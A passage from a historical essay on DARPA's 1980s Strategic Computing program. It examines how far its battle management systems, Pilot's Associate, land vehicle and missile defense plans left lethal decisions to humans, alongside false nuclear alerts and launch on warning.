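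The sentence looks careless, but the rest of the passage makes it unlikely that DARPA was proposing to remove the admiral. In the next paragraph, DARPA says the machine prepares a plan for "the option selected by the decision maker", and in the naval example, too, the commander chooses before the operation plan is prepared. So the preference is the commander's, and to "execute" it means to issue orders. DARPA also opens the passage by discussing the management of large enterprises in general, so "the system" in its list might include the human staff.

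Still, an admiral who chooses a course of action has not yet chosen any particular target. Suppose he decides to strike the enemy's airfields rather than wait for an attack. The operation plan must then settle which aircraft will go, what each will hit and when. DARPA does not mention him reading this plan before the machine sends it out. Perhaps the agency assumed he would, since few admirals would let orders leave the ship unread. But in DARPA's sequence, the last human choice on the flagship comes before the details exist. The system would be at level 3 or 4 when it ranks the options and at level 5 when it issues the orders, with the admiral's approval covering only their outline. The officers who received the orders could still question them.

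DARPA's timeline for the naval system, in an appendix to the plan, uses more modest language. It includes threat assessment with several competing hypotheses, recommendations for a defensive response and help with planning strikes. It also lists the knowledge the system's simulation would contain, including the rules of engagement, weapon characteristics and rules of thumb for planning.

In the main text, DARPA lists the rules of engagement as one of the criteria for comparing outcomes, along with protecting friendly forces and damaging the enemy. This is a strange way to treat an order, because a commander can accept more danger to his ships in return for more damage to the enemy, but he can't trade away an instruction not to fire first. Suppose one option scores 8 points for protecting the fleet and 9 for damaging the enemy, and loses 5 for breaking a rule, for a total of 12. It would beat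 an option that follows the rules but scores only 6 and 4, for a total of 10. DARPA may have meant the program to discard options that break the rules before comparing the others, but it didn't say so.

The machine was also supposed to draw on "previous experience" when it generated options. John Cushman, a retired Army general, warned in the Defense Science Board report that modern war on land, in the air and at sea had no real experts, because nobody had experience of it. He suggested using realistic simulations to train experts, then turning their knowledge into rules. Under Cushman's scheme, a commander would choose among options that came largely from war games.

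Everett wrote that in this kind of arrangement the decision maker "does not deal directly with the sensor inputs ...", meaning the computer's picture of the situation. This didn't worry him in itself, because he thought people also act on a mental model of the world. But he added that they get into trouble when the model is inaccurate.

Everett did worry about "the goal of replacing the most expert people". Brooks agreed in a letter of May 1984, arguing that the Navy should automate from the bottom up and that "the mind of the commander should be the last target for replacement". He could not imagine any sane person trusting a battle plan generated by a machine on DARPA's schedule.

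DARPA had left the choice of action with the commander, so it is unfair to summarize the naval system as an attempt to automate the commander's thinking. But Brooks and Everett, advisers who were friendly to the Pentagon and enthusiastic about computers, saw it that way. Hostility alone therefore can't explain why outside critics read the proposal in much the same way.

Everett wanted to start by replacing staff who did routine work, while keeping enough people to improvise when something unexpected happened. He was less protective of human judgment in an appendix on electronic warfare that he wrote with James Croke. They accepted that planning which enemy signals to jam would need some human intervention, but wanted to limit it because it took too much time. They also wanted aircraft jammers to adapt immediately when the enemy responded. Everett may have been more willing to limit human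 involvement here because jamming a radar doesn't itself kill anyone, but the need for speed had clearly influenced him despite his skepticism.

### Missile defense and changing orders

DARPA reported in its own plan that military commanders were "particularly concerned" about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules of engagement might change quickly. A machine with orders to fire only if attacked might need new orders the next day to fire at any hostile aircraft that came near, and its original orders back the day after if diplomats had made progress. Somebody would have to update every machine, including any that were out of contact.

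DARPA's extreme example of this problem was missile defense, where it expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems even though the factors affecting decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. Its only answer to the commanders was a general promise of better computers.

William Perry and Duane Adams were more specific in their appendix to the Defense Science Board report. Their missile defense system, "once enabled", would have to be able to operate without human intervention. A person would therefore decide whether to switch it on, and the machine would decide how to respond to particular missiles, which puts it at level 7 or higher. Perry and Adams also suggested writing the rules of engagement into a rule-based program, so that people could change them as world tensions rose or fell. This would partly meet the commanders' objection, but only by moving all the human control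 into the policy loop.

Perry and Adams, however, did not think that missile defense needed artificial intelligence. They expected ordinary programs to track the missiles, assign the weapons and assess the results more efficiently than artificial intelligence would. They saw more promise for artificial intelligence before an attack, in monitoring a crisis and helping leaders explore ways to avoid a nuclear exchange. So in the most heavily automated weapon that the panel considered, conventional software would do the shooting and artificial intelligence would mostly give advice, which suggests that the most sophisticated programs did not pose the greatest threat to human control.

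### What DARPA committed itself to

The Defense Science Board panel wrote that "computers are decision-aids, not weapons" in a passage urging engineers to work closely with the officers who would use the machines. It was not setting a limit on what computers should be allowed to do. The panel also warned readers not to expect "smart weapons" from Strategic Computing, which it called a plan for developing technology. That warning fairly describes the three demonstrations.

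The panel had spent much of the summer of 1983 hearing about weapons. In June, the Navy office responsible for a submarine fire control system, which prepares torpedoes for launch, predicted that later versions would include knowledge-based expertise. In July, the panel heard a briefing on missiles that find their targets by matching what their sensors detect with stored images. In August, the members listed missile defense as a possible application and named Aegis and Patriot as the candidates. The Defense Science Board minutes of these three meetings record no discussion of who would authorize an attack.

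DARPA was clear about some of the human roles. The pilot would stay in the cockpit, the commander would choose the naval action, and the vehicle in its example would only report the targets it found. DARPA also openly wanted the same technology to serve attack vehicles and homing weapons. The first premise is therefore true if having "a part" in lethal decisions includes finding targets, judging threats and proposing attacks, but the plan doesn't support the claim that the three demonstration systems were to decide whom to kill.

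DARPA did not make human control a requirement, though. It listed eight considerations for choosing applications, including the gain in military capability, the demands on the technology and the involvement of all three services. None concerned which decisions people should keep. DARPA proposed to judge the pilot's associate by comparing combat performance with and without it on an instrumented range. An associate could do well on that test either by giving the pilot good advice or by making his decisions for him.

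## Advisory aids: the defenders' case and the systems that were built

In the 1984 testimony that Newman relayed, Cooper promised that computers would free commanders for larger questions. On this view, an admiral's judgment is no purer without an aid, because he decides with half his reports unread and no one has chosen which ones he reads.

This addresses the critics' own concern, since a person may have more time for the work that needs common sense if a machine does the reading and filing.

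### What the defenders meant by "control"

In his 1993 interview with Norberg, Cooper recalled Kahn's view that DARPA should work on "controlling the information that flows around in defense systems". This modest kind of control fits the description of the machines as advisers. But in 1984 Pentagon officials also told Congress that men and computers would "operate as collaborators in the control of complex weapon systems". Cooper said that the future balance of military power could depend on applying "superintelligent computers" to the control of advanced weapons, and he mentioned no human in that sentence.

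"Control" has at least two meanings here. An engineer says that a computer controls a missile when it moves the fins, which computers had been doing for years. A commander controls a missile by deciding whether to fire it. Cooper may have meant only the engineer's sense, but "collaborators" is an odd word for a person and an adviser he can ignore, because a collaborator does part of the job.

Cooper had a chance to clear this up at the 1984 Senate hearing on the Strategic Defense Initiative, but he handled it badly. According to Roland and Shiman, Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked whether anyone could realistically notify the president before space weapons had to fire. Cooper called the question hypothetical and suggested that Biden was turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden answered that he didn't want the program in the hands of "a man like you", and members of CPSR decided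 that they didn't want Strategic Computing in his hands either. The exchange concerned a different program, so it is weak evidence about aids for pilots, but it helps explain why Cooper's assurances about human control didn't persuade CPSR's members.

Cooper also told Norberg about a later project he considered a success. A young engineer at Lockheed had built a large expert system to control spacecraft, then started a company to sell it. The program contained "all the knowledge that console operators have", so it could do their work. Cooper was proud of this, with good reason, and he didn't offer it as a model for weapons. Still, the program replaced its experts rather than advising them, and it used the same kind of technology as the decision aids.

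Stefik's judgment in *Strategic computing at DARPA* that the program was "basically sound" is of limited help on this question. He was assessing an effort to build faster and more intelligent systems, and such research can be sound whether a person or a machine decides to fire. He also found problems with how DARPA had defined the program.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote a short note called *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984). He proposed a group by that name that would look for ways to improve society with computers, for example by building databases detailed enough to expose people with fake medical or law degrees. The note doesn't mention weapons or DARPA, and it isn't a reply to the critics' organization of the same name, though McCarthy may have been teasing that group by suggesting that responsible professionals ought to be finding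 good uses for computers. That would be a disagreement about what the profession should spend its time on, not a defense of battle management.

Saul Amarel, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1985 to 1987, gave the clearest account of what the machines were supposed to do. Roland and Shiman report that he wanted computing to "facilitate, assist, and amplify" what military people did. He thought some machines, like the land vehicle, would take primary responsibility for action, while others, like the Pilot's Associate, would advise and assist a person. He gave the highest priority to systems that helped with planning and command. His account, unlike Cooper's testimony, is specific enough to check against the machines.

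### How the Pilot's Associate worked out what a pilot wanted

The Air Force did most of the detailed planning for the Pilot's Associate. In February 1986, two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft, won contracts to build versions of it. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, describe the result as a system "to help pilots make decisions". Separate parts assessed the situation around the aircraft, checked the aircraft's own equipment, planned the mission, planned the tactics, and managed the exchange of information with the pilot. *The Pilot's Associate*, an engineering paper on the project, gives the system's purpose as making the pilot more aware of the situation by helping with information and with control of the aircraft.

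The government left the contractors a lot of freedom. One Air Force scientist recalled that the statement of work had become "an almost philosophical document" rather than a list of specifications, so it probably did not list which actions needed the pilot's approval. However, experienced flight crews, who had an obvious interest in that question, advised on the design throughout.

To help without waiting for orders, the associate had to infer what the pilot was trying to do. In *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, McCoy of McDonnell and Boys of Texas Instruments proposed building a model of human behavior into the machine to do this. DARPA had imagined each pilot training his own associate, but McCoy and Boys thought pilots would have little time for that.

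Engineers normally use such a model to predict what a pilot will do. The model starts with the demands on him, such as landing gear to retract, falling oil pressure, a gust of wind or an enemy missile site. It ranks these demands and concentrates on the most pressing ones. It then searches a library for procedures that would meet them, ranks those procedures and predicts that the pilot will carry out the best one.

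The associate would run the same reasoning backwards:

1. It observes what the pilot does with the stick, throttle, switches, touch panel, helmet sight and voice. It may also track where he is looking.
2. It checks whether the action fits a procedure that it already believes he is carrying out. If so, it becomes more confident in that belief. If not, either the belief was wrong or he has started something else as well.
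3. It infers the purpose of the procedure from the stage of the mission, the current threats and what he has just done.
4. It infers which demands he is responding to, and so how he must see the situation.

A pilot who opens the aircraft systems menu might want any item on it. But if there were signs of engine trouble a moment earlier that he would have noticed, the associate can infer that he wants the detailed engine display.

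McCoy and Boys list three sources of a pilot's intent, which involve very different amounts of consent. With a simple command, the pilot says exactly what to do. With a complex command, he says what he wants and the machine works out the steps. The associate can also infer his intent from his behavior, without him saying anything. McCoy and Boys wanted this shift away from exact commands because it would turn the pilot from an operator into a manager who could say that something should be done without saying precisely how.

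The difficulty comes when the pilot does something the model didn't predict. McCoy and Boys suggest that the machine may have misidentified his goals, or that he may have left out a step or missed some critical information. The associate could then "recommend or perform corrective actions", and the difference between the two matters a great deal. Suppose a pilot lines up a shot and then doesn't take it because he has recognized the other aircraft as friendly. The associate might treat this good decision as a missed step. The pilot could ignore a recommendation to fire, but if the associate could perform the step itself, it might kill someone.

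DARPA answered that the associate would start actions on its own only by prior arrangement. Under that rule, the machine could use a guess about the pilot's intent to choose what to show him, but it could take only the actions he had authorized beforehand. The rule is sensible, but the designers would have had to impose it themselves, because there is no such limit in the method for guessing intent.

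An essay on the program published by the Good Science Project, a group concerned with how governments fund research, describes a simulated cockpit run of Lockheed's version in March 1988. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares to mislead incoming missiles. It acted by itself on some housekeeping and defensive tasks but left the flying to the pilot. The account does not mention it launching missiles.

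The system also needed 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. Advice that a pilot needed within two seconds would have taken twelve. Lockheed hadn't used the fastest computers available, and everyone expected better ones. The guesswork was harder to fix. The essay quotes Banks and Lizza, who managed the project for the Air Force, as concluding that methods for modeling pilots and reasoning under uncertainty had not been ready for what the associate was supposed to do.

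### From a warning to a missile launch

Suppose a pilot flies a combat mission with a finished associate. The events and the pilot's instructions are invented, but the associate's abilities come from the contractors' designs and the 1988 demonstration.

1. Before takeoff, the pilot tells the associate to release flares whenever it detects an incoming missile, and never to release a weapon without a spoken order. He has consented in advance to the use of flares.
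2. Over enemy territory, the sensors pick up an aircraft ahead. The associate labels it a hostile fighter. It doesn't ask the pilot to confirm this.
3. The associate compares turning away with attacking and puts attacking first. The pilot sees the ranking, but he had no part in it.
4. The pilot turns towards the aircraft to get a better look. The associate takes this as a sign that he means to attack and brings up the weapons display. He hasn't agreed to attack, and he can ignore the display.
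5. A sensor reports a missile in the air. The associate releases flares under the permission from step 1.
6. The pilot looks at the aircraft through his helmet sight and designates it as the target. He has now consented to the choice of target.
7. He says "Fire!" and the associate launches a missile. He has consented to the attack.

The pilot chose the target and ordered the attack, so this was not an automated lethal decision. The associate is at most at level 5 on the ten-level scale for the launch, which needs the pilot's order, and at about level 7 for the flares.

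But suppose the other aircraft was friendly and the missile came from a battery on the ground. The pilot then consented twice to shooting down a friendly aircraft that he believed was an enemy fighter. The mistake occurred at step 2, which didn't require his consent, and the missile warning then seemed to confirm it. Requiring his consent at step 2 might have helped, but it would also have given him one more thing to check, when the associate was meant to give him fewer.

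Roland and Shiman give "Fire!" as an example of a spoken order that an associate could easily turn into a launch signal. But the best speech recognition they describe from 1987, a Carnegie Mellon system with a 1,000-word vocabulary, was 95 percent accurate. That is accurate enough for changing a display, though a pilot would also want a switch for launching missiles.

The pilot's role would depend on the instruction he gave in step 1, much as the operator's role in Patriot depended on a setting. If he told the associate to fire at anything he designated, step 7 would disappear, and looking at a target through the helmet sight would be enough to launch. If he told it to fire at anything it labeled hostile, step 6 would disappear too, and the decision would be automated under the definition used for the air defense systems. The sensors, expert systems and missile would be the same under the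 original instruction and both alternatives.

### What the battle management programs recommended

DARPA's naval system became two projects, one for Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor and one for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*.

The Pearl Harbor project was to have five expert systems. One of them, the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), monitored the readiness of the fleet and helped to assign ships according to their condition and abilities. If a destroyer broke down, for instance, the staff had to find another ship fit for the job that could arrive in time. Roland and Shiman report that by 1987 FRESH could do in ninety minutes what usually took the staff fifteen hours, and that the Navy routinely used it to keep track of its ships.

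The Navy tested these programs in a room near the operational headquarters. They received the same data as the headquarters, but the Navy isolated them so that they couldn't accidentally affect real operations. This kept advice clearly separate from action, because a recommendation could reach the fleet only if an officer took it up. FRESH's recommendations were also about which ships were available, not whom to attack.

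The Capabilities Assessment Expert System, or CASES, was to compare the strength of American and hostile forces. Work on it began only in August 1987. Its comparisons could influence a decision to fight but wouldn't select a target. The other three programs were to simulate campaigns, write operations plans and help develop strategy for a whole theater of war. These three came closest to what had worried Brooks and Everett. The contractors hadn't started on any of them by the end of 1987, so the Navy got its help from the bottom up, much as Brooks had advised.

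The project on the *Carl Vinson* was nearer to combat. Carnegie Mellon University designed a program called the Combat Action Team to assess threats to a carrier group and recommend countermeasures. One component was meant to recognize and announce threats, and another to interview experienced officers and turn their answers into rules. The Navy installed a version early in 1986, tried it in exercises that May and then took an improved one on a six-month tour of the western Pacific. The ship's officers decided what to do with its recommendations. They could hardly have let it run a battle, because it couldn't keep up with events.

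Much of the information the Combat Action Team program needed was secret, and the university's researchers didn't have security clearances or want them. They developed the program with made-up data and sent it to a Navy laboratory, which added the real information and removed it before sending the program back for more work. Navy staff made long visits to the university to help with this problem. But the researchers could never watch the program run on the real information, so they were badly placed to explain a strange recommendation to the officer who received it.

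The Army's version, AirLand Battle Management, was a later addition to Strategic Computing. Two of its expert systems would help corps and division staffs plan their movements, and a third would plan the corps' artillery support. An artillery plan is much closer to a lethal decision than a list of available ships, because it helps determine where shells will fall. Roland and Shiman describe these programs as aids to a staff, so on their account the officers and their commander would still decide whether to act on a plan before the guns fired.

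DARPA hoped to cut the time for preparing a corps battle plan from three days to two hours. The defenders could fairly say that this would give the staff seventy more hours to think. But officers also learn about a plan by preparing it. An officer who has spent a day finding out that the guns can't cover a certain bridge will notice at once if the final plan assumes they can, while one who receives a finished plan after two hours would find the mistake only by checking. So the staff would need to spend some of the saved time getting to know the plan, and a commander in a hurry might not let them.

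### Did the land vehicle carry a weapon?

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was responsible for driving itself, but it carried no weapon. This weakens what should be the critics' best case, since the vehicle was Amarel's example of a machine with primary responsibility for action. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built it, put a fiberglass shell on an eight-wheeled chassis and filled it with computers and an air-conditioning system. The vehicle had a video camera at the front and later a laser range finder. It would also have made a poor fighting machine. In a story that the Good Science Project essay repeats, one Army officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white.

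In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, slower than most people walk. Its software looked for the edges of the road in camera images and steered down the middle. When an image seemed unreliable, the software could substitute a road constructed from stored data, which it did eighteen times, usually for less than a metre. This was a reasonable way to keep a slow vehicle moving on a test track, but it would be unacceptable for a weapon to fill in missing targets this way.

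Later, shadows and dirt on the pavement made it hard for the vehicle to recognize a road, let alone an enemy. DARPA did pay other research groups to work on detecting and following moving vehicles and people, but an unarmed scout needs that ability too, at least to avoid hitting them. By 1987, the agency had dropped its goal of having computer vision good enough for reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1993.

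This vehicle therefore needed no rules of engagement, although CPSR had asked who would program them. DARPA put its plans for armed machines into a separate "smart weapons" project, which began in 1986.

### Choosing from a machine's list

All of these prototypes left the final decision to attack to a person. A critic can accept this and still object that whoever draws up and ranks the options has already done much of the deciding.

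Nathaniel Borenstein, a computer scientist and pacifist, made a related point to NATO officers in 1987 at a workshop on making military command systems easier to use. As he recalls in *My life as a NATO collaborator* (Borenstein, 1989), he asked what would happen if an operator with only seconds to respond pressed the "help" button and the computer recommended pressing the red button. If people always took such advice, he argued, the loop would be "closed almost as effectively as if humans weren't involved".

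A retired British air commodore told Borenstein that the existing systems used cryptic codes, so that someone who wanted to know how many planes were at a base might have to type "DD c=b 27 a16". Senior officers were reluctant to rely on such systems in a crisis, which Borenstein thought was sensible. He feared that more user-friendly programs would be less reliable and that people would trust them more.

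Borenstein's argument depends on people doing what the computer recommends, and only experiments can show how often they do. The objection about options doesn't depend on that assumption. An admiral who distrusts his computer can reject two of its three plans, but he won't choose a fourth that the program discarded unless he thinks of it himself.

Another Strategic Computing project shows the same effect with targets. It screened radar images for military equipment because the radar produced more images than intelligence officers could examine in time. An officer could check every image the program passed on and reject the mistakes, but he wouldn't see the images it had dropped. This is partly reassuring for lethal decisions, since nobody fires at a target the program has missed, but a dropped image might also have shown that the tanks were leaving and so given a reason not to fire.

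McCoy and Boys suggest ranking a pilot's possible actions by how many demands each would meet, how much time and equipment it would need, and any other measure of how desirable it is. Suppose the pilot in the earlier example needs to survive, reach his target on time and save fuel. A successful attack on the other aircraft would meet all three demands, but turning away would meet only the first, so attacking would rank higher on that count. The count leaves out any doubt about whether the aircraft is an enemy, unless the designers have included that doubt among the other measures. The pilot can disagree with the ranking, but an engineer in St. Louis has influenced his choice by designing it, perhaps years earlier.

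The defenders reply that human staffs have always narrowed the options. A general's officers bring him a few plans, usually including one they like best, and may not mention why they dropped the others. The fifteen hours of staff work that FRESH replaced must have included much of this filtering. Staff officers also have careers to protect, and some tell the general what he wants to hear. A program has no career to protect, and engineers can test it by giving it the same problem repeatedly with one fact changed.

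This reply defeats the general objection. If choosing from someone else's list didn't count as deciding, hardly any commander in history would have decided anything. But the reply works only as far as a program resembles a staff. A general can ask his officers what they left out, and a worried captain may speak up without being asked. Officers at Pearl Harbor could question their system in ordinary English, with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. That would help them find out what was in the program, but not what nobody had thought to include.

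Staff officers also disagree with one another, which can be useful because it shows their commander that the situation is doubtful. Lockheed's engineers found that the expert systems in the Pilot's Associate sometimes gave conflicting advice because each had its own objective. They used what they called a plan and goal graph to help the system infer what the pilot wanted and give him consistent advice. They had little choice, since a pilot under attack has no time to resolve disagreements. But a pilot who sees only the reconciled advice may feel surer than he should.

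The comparison with a staff also fits an admiral much better than a pilot. FRESH took over work that other people had done for the admiral. The pilot of a single-seat fighter had no staff, so when the associate assessed threats and ranked responses, it took over work he had done himself. An admiral who didn't like FRESH's list could tell a lieutenant to draw up another, but the pilot had nobody to ask for one.

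## Shrinking decision time

A pilot who doubts his associate's advice needs somebody to ask and time to think of something better. The second premise of the charge is that faster war takes this time away. Military decisions take anywhere from seconds to days, but DARPA and its critics both wrote as if the premise were true of modern war in general.

Decision time is what a person has left after the machines have done their part:

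decision time = warning time − detection and processing − weapon reaction

A missile skimming the sea towards a ship at 300 metres per second flies so low that the curve of the earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is close, say 20 kilometres away. It will then arrive in about 67 seconds. The following delays are invented to show how that time is used up. The radar and its computer take 10 seconds to confirm the detection. The captain wants to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres out, so he can't use the last 17 seconds of its flight. His own missile takes 7 seconds to launch and 8 to fly those 5 kilometres, which leaves him 25 seconds to decide whether to fire.

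A trained officer can look at a second display and give an order in 25 seconds. But if four missiles arrive together, he has about six seconds for each. If a single missile comes twice as fast, the warning time halves to 33 seconds. The last 8 are useless, and the ship's own delays, which are no shorter than before, use up the other 25, so the officer has no time left to decide.

Better equipment can also add time. If a patrol aircraft detects the slower missile 100 kilometres from the ship, the captain has nearly five minutes. If a faster computer confirms the threat in 2 seconds instead of 10, he gains 8 seconds, but he must then trust an identification he has even less chance of checking.

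### Shooting at a missile as it rises

Missile defense left the least time for decisions in DARPA's plan. An intercontinental missile is most worth attacking during its boost phase, while its engines are burning and it still carries all its warheads and decoys. The Office of Technology Assessment (1985), which advised Congress, said this phase typically lasts three to five minutes.

*Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, explained that in that time a defense must detect the launch, determine that an attack is really happening, decide to shoot and assign its weapons. It warned that waiting for a human to approve the first shot would impose "extreme time constraints".

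The Soviets could also make the time much shorter by building missiles that burned out faster and released their warheads within about ten seconds. The analysts estimated that the time available to destroy a missile before it had released its warheads could then fall from about 700 seconds to about 50, assuming the defense had already spent 20 seconds getting ready. These changes would reduce the weight that each missile could carry by 10 to 20 percent.

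Any human decision would have to fit into the 20 seconds of preparation or use up some of the 50 seconds of shooting. If an officer took an extra 20 seconds to consult a superior, the shooting time against the faster missiles would fall to 30 seconds. In most of the analysts' cases, the number of laser satellites needed was inversely proportional to the shooting time, so the consultation would require about two-thirds more satellites. Against the missiles of 1985, it would require only about 3 percent more.

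Designers could make up for some delay by using faster interceptors or lower orbits, both of which shorten the trip to the target. *Reduction in coverage of KEW (kinetic energy weapons) boost-phase-intercept system*, a study finished in 1986, weighs these options against a longer "commitment delay". Even so, the National Academies later estimated that the time from detection to the end of boost was often as little as a minute and was unlikely to exceed 250 seconds even for slower missiles.

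The Office of Technology Assessment suggested a compromise. On ordinary days, a person would have to approve the use of the boost-phase weapons, and later layers of the defense would deal with any surprise attack that came too quickly for approval. In a crisis, the system could fire at boosters by itself. Leaders would delegate that decision in advance but keep control of the weapons most of the time. But the Soviets would have more reason to attack by surprise, while the boost-phase weapons still needed human approval.

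The later layers of a missile defense allow more time to authorize their use. Interceptors near the target might have only tens of seconds to launch after a warhead reentered the atmosphere, but their crews would have had almost half an hour to prepare. A president could give the authorization while the warheads were on their way, even if nobody had time to approve each shot.

### "Decision by computer"

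The administration's own officials had already told senators about this problem in April 1984, at the hearing where Cooper clashed with Tsongas and Biden. Cooper testified alongside George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, SDI's director. *Computers and People* reprinted a *Los Angeles Times* account of the hearing as part of the critics' assessment. The three officials acknowledged that a space-based laser would have to fire at boosters on extraordinarily short notice, which might leave no time for the White House to decide and might even require a computer to do so.

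Senator Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts responded angrily. He suggested running R2-D2, the robot from the *Star Wars* films, for president in the 1990s, because at least "he'd be on line all the time". Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision-making process, and Keyworth said that he certainly hadn't told him.

Senator Joseph Biden of Delaware asked whether an error might provoke the Soviets into launching a real attack. He began to pose a hypothetical in which the president himself had made a mistake, but Cooper interrupted to ask why, adding, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." In the newspaper's account, this remark drew Biden's retort about not wanting Cooper in charge.

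Ornstein, Smith and Suchman took Cooper's remark to mean that computers could take over critical decisions and correct human judgment. He may have meant something more modest, such as a lock that would stop a president from firing when the sensors had detected nothing. The president would still have to give the order. But Cooper didn't explain, and even a lock like this wouldn't have answered Biden, because it couldn't catch an error in the sensors it depended on.

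The issue reached a much larger audience in the presidential debate of 21 October 1984. Reagan's opponent, Walter Mondale, said the most dangerous aspect of the missile defense proposal was that "we would delegate to computers the decision as to whether to start a war". According to the Miller Center's transcript, he said that a president wouldn't have time to decide, and that a computer might mistake an oil fire or a jet's exhaust for a missile, "and off we go".

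Reagan's rebuttal was mostly about his offer to share the technology with the Soviet Union. He also said he had never specified what kind of weapon it would be or where it would go. He did not respond to the point about computers.

Mondale's claim was evidently the one that Lemmons attributed to ignorance or demagoguery in *Byte* a few months later. That was unfair, because Reagan's own officials had told the Senate much the same thing about the lack of time. But the computer would decide only whether to shoot at rockets, and Mondale had confused that with the decision to send nuclear missiles to Moscow. A laser that fired at an oil fire would not in itself start a nuclear war.

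A mistake could still kill people, for example if the laser hit a rocket carrying cosmonauts. The Office of Technology Assessment also noted that the other side would almost certainly notice if the defense became active, and that this could start or worsen a crisis. So Mondale was right that the machine might have to act before the president could, but he exaggerated what it would decide.

### The false alerts

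The warning system gave people minutes rather than seconds to judge an alert, and they needed that time. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reported to the Senate that officers at the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980. These were about sensor signals that had to be explained or changes to the sensors. The officers held another 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. They went on to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior people, only four times. They had never called the final kind of conference, which includes the president.

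A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) reports that warning satellites provided data within minutes and that radars could detect the missiles by about halfway through their flight. Missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive much sooner.

The training tape that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman mentioned caused a false alert on 9 November 1979. The alert lasted six minutes, and ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada. Officers checked the raw data from the warning sensors, which showed no missiles. They made the same check in the next alert, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

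That alert came early on 3 June 1980, when a display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later, it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines, and about 100 B-52s got ready to leave. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles. By Borning's account, the officers cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds.

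Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the officers didn't believe the warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers on the displays didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The failing chip that the critics had cited caused the false warning by putting 2s in place of some of the zeros in a routine test message from the North American warning center.

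Even so, stopping the response took longer than judging the warning. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after the commander of the warning center had confirmed there was no threat, because its crew was already carrying out the alert procedure. Three days later, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, the false warning returned and the bomber crews started their engines again.

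The Soviet alert came on 26 September 1983, a month before DARPA published its plan. The country's new warning satellites signalled that five missiles were on their way from the United States. An American land-based missile would have needed about half an hour to arrive, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He didn't think anyone would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. He distrusted the new system, and the ground radars hadn't confirmed the launches, so he reported a false alarm.

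A few minutes were enough in these cases because people could compare the warning with a second sensor or with their idea of what an attack would look like. Such checks would have been too slow for missile defense. The June alert lasted 3 minutes and 12 seconds, more than two minutes longer than the boost phase of a fast-burning missile.

After June 1980, the Strategic Air Command made its response to warnings a little slower so that a person could check them. The duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. Under the new instructions, in most circumstances, he first had to compare the data coming directly from the sensors with the warning center's version.

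Borning worried that "data fusion" would work against such checks. Engineers were developing programs to combine reports from many sources into a single picture, because people could no longer do this by hand. He expected people to have less time to check the results as the amount of data grew. The programs might also remove evidence that people needed for those checks. In June 1980, officers could see that two sources disagreed, which was the best evidence of a fault. A program that had already reconciled the sources might have hidden the disagreement.

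None of these alerts came when the two countries were on the brink of war. Borning thought officers would be less ready to blame the computer in a crisis, and gave an example from before the computerized warning systems existed. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received four reports that together suggested a Soviet move: unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles. In fact, the jets were swans, the fighters were an escort for Syria's president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on a planned exercise.

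### Launch on warning

The officers in these alerts could wait because nobody had to launch a nuclear missile before they finished checking. A policy of launch on warning would change that, because a country would fire its missiles when its sensors showed an attack coming, before any enemy warhead had exploded. Supporters argued that missiles had become accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos, so a country that waited might lose its own.

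Richard Garwin, a physicist and defense consultant, proposed a limited version, for use only if American submarines became vulnerable. As Borning describes it, the United States would fire about 50 missiles on the evidence of several infrared satellites, without waiting for radar. Planners would settle the decision process beforehand, so leaders would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way. The missiles could take off unarmed and arm only if they received a coded order in flight.

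Launching the missiles unarmed would give leaders more time to decide, since they could keep checking after the launch. Garwin also calculated that random noise was extremely unlikely to produce a valid code. Borning accepted the calculation but thought it ignored most of what could go wrong. The plan gave up the cross-check between satellites and radar. The Soviets would also see 50 missiles coming towards them and might fire back, whether or not the missiles were armed.

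Science for the People's *Launch On Warning* cites Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who in 1969 thought launch on warning was technically workable but feared it because of the danger of false alarms. Carter (1985) listed disaster from sensor errors among the alarming possibilities that analysts of nuclear command had raised.

American officials would not say plainly whether they had a policy of launch on warning. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command testified that the country must keep the option, because an enemy who couldn't rule it out would have to plan for it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Congress that the forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning". A citizen named Johnson sued the secretary of defense, arguing that launch on warning left so little time that it unlawfully passed the president's powers to subordinates.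 Borning gives all three views, and Blair's is the most troubling, because forces prepared only to fire quickly may leave a president little real choice, whatever the official policy is.

But no physical limit forced leaders to decide so fast. Phillips, in *No Launch on Warning*, later argued for waiting the few extra minutes until a warhead had exploded, which would remove the risk of starting a war over a false warning. A country that waited might lose many of its land-based missiles. Its submarines at sea would survive to retaliate, so relying on them more would reduce the pressure to hurry. Borning similarly attributed the pressure for launch on warning partly to the belief that missiles in fixed silos were essential.

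### The cycle of speed

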